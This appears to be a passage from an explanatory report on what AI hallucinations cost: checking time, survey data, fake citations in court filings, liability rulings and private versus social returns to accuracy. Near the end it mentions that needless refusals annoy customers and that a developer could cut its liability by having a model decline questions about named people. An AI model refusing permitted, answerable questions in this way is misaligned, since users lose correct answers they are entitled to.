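Users lose more time by underestimating the error rate than by overestimating it. In Lijo's model, with κ at 5 minutes, a user who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are can lose 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost later to missed errors. A user who believes they are ten times more common loses 7 minutes to needless checking.

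Lijo tested part of the theory on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. When told the true error rate, the reviewer switched between checking everything and checking almost nothing near the point where the stated costs broke even. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment used one model with explicit instructions about costs, so people may behave differently.

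### How much people check

Checking takes up a large part of some jobs. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study in which programmers spent 22.4% of their sessions thinking about and verifying suggestions from Copilot, a coding assistant. The programmers labelled their own recordings afterwards, so the figure is partly self-reported.

Checking outputs also limits how much time a faster model can save. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster than experts. According to Lijo, the GDPval paper puts GPT-5's speedup at only 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert has reviewed each output and redone the failures. Review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times even if every output had been correct.

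Surveys disagree about how many people check at all, and all of the following figures are self-reported:

- *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it. Over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much.
- The same paper cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content.
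- In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of users said they cross-checked answers against outside sources.
- In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), between 0% and 8% of students, depending on the assignment, reported no checking.
- In a company survey in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), 52% never or rarely clicked the sources shown with AI answers about personnel matters.

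Someone who checks some answers and trusts others could truthfully be counted on either side of these results. "Checking" can also mean very different things. The students most often checked by reasoning through the answer themselves, which can expose a faulty argument but not necessarily a false fact. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) likewise found that people do not verify consistently. It reported that 52.2% checked to ensure accuracy before sharing information, which suggests that some adjust their checking to the stakes.

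Skipping a check is sensible when an error would do little harm. The risk is greatest when the person who saves time by skipping it isn't the one harmed by the error. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a March 2026 paper that found service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this conflict by giving the worker and the institution separate interests.

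If the worker in the first example bears only a tenth of the cost of an undetected error, or 19 minutes, the error rate above which checking benefits the worker rises to 21%. At a 10% error rate, the worker gains an average of 7.1 minutes per answer without checking and 5.0 with checking, and so skips the check. When the full cost of errors is included, each unchecked answer loses an average of 10 minutes.

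The earlier result reverses for people who never check answers. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 3% is worth 14 minutes per answer to them, but cutting it from 3% to 1% only 4 minutes. If the surveys that found low rates of checking are right, the first improvements to a poor model may be the most valuable in many workplaces, because they prevent errors that nobody would have caught.

### Whether users choose accuracy

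Errors affect which tasks people give to a model. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) reports interviews with regular users, one of whom had stopped using language models to find sources for research manuscripts. That person judged that sorting through fabricated sources would take at least as long as finding real ones. Only one participant avoided language models entirely, so unreliable answers seem to have limited people's use of the models more often than they ended it.

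Adoption has grown despite well-known failures. Hicks cites a 2026 survey by the legal news service Law360 in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. These answers are also self-reported, and they do not show that lawyers are indifferent to accuracy, because the tools had improved and the price of a given accuracy had fallen.

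Sellers evidently expect accuracy to attract customers. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes researcher Damien Charlotin's review of how legal software companies market their products. He found that most of the companies had overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly. If customers can't test such claims, a company with a more accurate product will struggle to charge more for it.

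None of this measures how much extra a customer would pay for a lower error rate. A company could find out by offering similar customers two versions with the same speed and price but different error rates, then comparing how many renew.

### Fabricated citations in court

Court cases give the clearest public record of errors that users failed to catch. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and it omits fake citations that no court discussed.

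The worldwide total has grown quickly. The first two figures below come from Willison (2025) and eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the third from Charlotin's own page. The last two come from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

| Date | Decisions worldwide |
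|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

In October, 1,492 of the decisions were American. Langham (2026) counts 11 US cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to late July.

These totals are not error rates. The number of recorded cases is roughly:

AI-assisted filings × share containing an unnoticed fabrication × share of those that a court detects

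If AI use quadruples and courts become twice as good at spotting fabrications, the number of cases they catch rises fourfold even if the share of AI-assisted filings with fabrications halves. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the increase, since better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. But judges rarely reread old briefs, and fewer lawyers used AI in those years.

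The quarterly counts may have started to fall. Robert gives 462, 435 and 376 for the first three quarters of 2026, and 117 for the fourth quarter up to late November. Recent counts are incomplete because decisions reach the database late, so the third-quarter figure may still rise. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but the fourth quarter accounted for at most 117 of these, so at least 33 were decisions from earlier quarters.

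Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found less steady improvement, including a significant regression with GPT-5.1, which hallucinated at a rate of 6.57%. That model is a year old, so models may have improved since. The paper also found that newer models give more citations per document and draw on less familiar cases, which take longer to verify. A court could therefore face more work even if a smaller share of citations were false.

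### What a fake citation costs

Most penalties are modest. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, and 158 of them recorded a sum of money. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, including awards of legal fees. Another 885 US entries involved people representing themselves.

In a few cases, the client lost far more than the fine. In one trademark dispute, a lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of 60 cited cases did not exist, and he submitted more false citations after the judge questioned him. *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) reports that he ran the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. In February 2026, the court entered judgment against his client without deciding the merits. In October, it ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

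Rare errors add up over a legal brief as they do over a long answer. If each of a brief's 60 citations has an independent 1% chance of being fake, 45% of such briefs will contain at least one fake. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a lawyer who told an appeals court that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court still fined him $5,000 for the fabricated ones.

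The checking formula can include penalties. Suppose looking up a citation takes five minutes of a lawyer's time, worth $25, and a fake one costs the lawyer $3,000 if the court notices. If courts notice every fake citation, checking is worthwhile when the chance that a citation is fake exceeds about 0.8%. If they notice one in ten, the expected penalty is $300 and the threshold rises to about 8%. A lawyer who thought only about fines could then skip checks that protect the client and the court. Fake citations also burden judges, even when they impose no fine. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports judges' complaints that fake citations distract them from the merits.

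### When providers and deployers are liable

The penalties for these court filings fall on the people who submitted them, but other rulings have held companies responsible for what their own systems tell the public. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada over its chatbot's false statement about bereavement fares. Foley & Lardner's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses* notes that, besides the refund, the airline faced legal fees, bad publicity and lost goodwill.

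In May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich went further and held a developer, Google, directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had tied two publishers to scams. The court found that none of the linked sources made this connection (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). Google argued that users could check the sources, but the court replied that each summary read as a complete statement. It also reasoned that if Google were not liable, the people harmed would have nobody to sue (Canadian Lawyer, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

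The law remains unsettled. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports that a court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling in September 2026. Google's AI had attributed criminal proceedings against one professor to another man, and the court threatened fines of up to €250,000 per violation. In June, a Berlin court had treated Google's AI summaries as ordinary search results, but the summary in that case had accurately repeated what other sites said. Google settled the Munich case before a higher court could rule.

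The writer James Keene sued Google for at least $250 million after an AI Overview called him a murderer serving a life sentence. He had actually served 17 months for a marijuana offence. On 14 September 2026, a federal court in Illinois accepted two of Google's grounds for dismissal, rejected two others and let him amend his complaint, according to World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*. The $250 million is his demand, so it does not measure the cost of the error.

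### Totals for the whole economy

Some websites estimate the total cost of hallucinations to all businesses. A valid estimate would require the number of AI-assisted tasks, the share of errors that people miss, the average cost of a missed error and the time spent checking. It would also require a comparison with the errors people make and the time they take without AI.

The title of Roaming Pigs' *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* gives a figure of 4.3 hours per worker per week. At $50 an hour for 50 weeks, that comes to $10,750 per worker per year, or about $11 billion for a million workers and over $1 trillion for 100 million. The total therefore depends almost entirely on how many workers it includes. Time spent checking isn't necessarily lost, either, since a worker who checks for four minutes may still finish six minutes sooner than before.

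A total cost estimate of $67.4 billion also circulates online, but neither it nor any similar figure is reliable evidence unless it can be traced to a published method. Some people who write about these costs also have an interest in the answer. For example, Spivack argues in *The Hidden Cost Crisis* that unreliable AI content creates an urgent need for automated fact-checking.

### Private and social returns

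A developer's private return consists of the extra revenue it earns from fewer errors and the damages it avoids paying. The social return also includes what users gain without paying more, and the harm that other people avoid. Suppose an improvement costs $1 million, saves users $3 million and spares other people $1 million in harm. If the developer captures 20% of the users' gain and is liable for 10% of the harm to others, its private return is:

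0.2 × $3 million + 0.1 × $1 million = $0.7 million

The developer would lose $300,000 on an improvement worth $4 million to society. It would stop only because other people receive most of the benefit, but an outsider might conclude that further work would no longer improve the model.

False references in research papers can affect patients who had no part in choosing or checking the language model that produced them. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit, published in *The Lancet*, of 2.47 million biomedical papers. The rate of fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. At the time of the audit, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers. The lead author told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers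 find*, that such references could influence the guidelines doctors use to treat patients.

The number of fabricated references is uncertain. The *Lancet* audit found 4,046 in just over three years, whereas *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates 146,932 in 2025 alone. Both studies found a sharp rise. Each covered about 2.5 million papers, so the gap between their figures must come from their methods or the mix of papers.

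Better models may not reverse this rise quickly. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by *Nature*, which found that the newest models almost never invent sources. Fabricated references in papers have still increased, probably because more researchers use language models, including older ones. Readers of papers written with older models don't benefit from improvements in the newest ones.

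The gap between private and social returns is wider for some harmful outputs. Someone who asks for help with a weapon does not want a safer answer, so refusing benefits potential victims rather than the user. Needless refusals also annoy paying customers. A developer guided only by what its users will pay for would therefore spend too little on safeguards.

Liability can narrow the gap. In the $1 million example, making the developer pay for half of the harm to others would raise its private return to $1.1 million, enough to justify the improvement. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that excusing businesses for their AI's mistakes would reward them for replacing human writers, lawyers and doctors. But a developer can also reduce its liability by having its model decline to answer questions about named people. That would protect people like Keene, but users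 would lose many correct answers.
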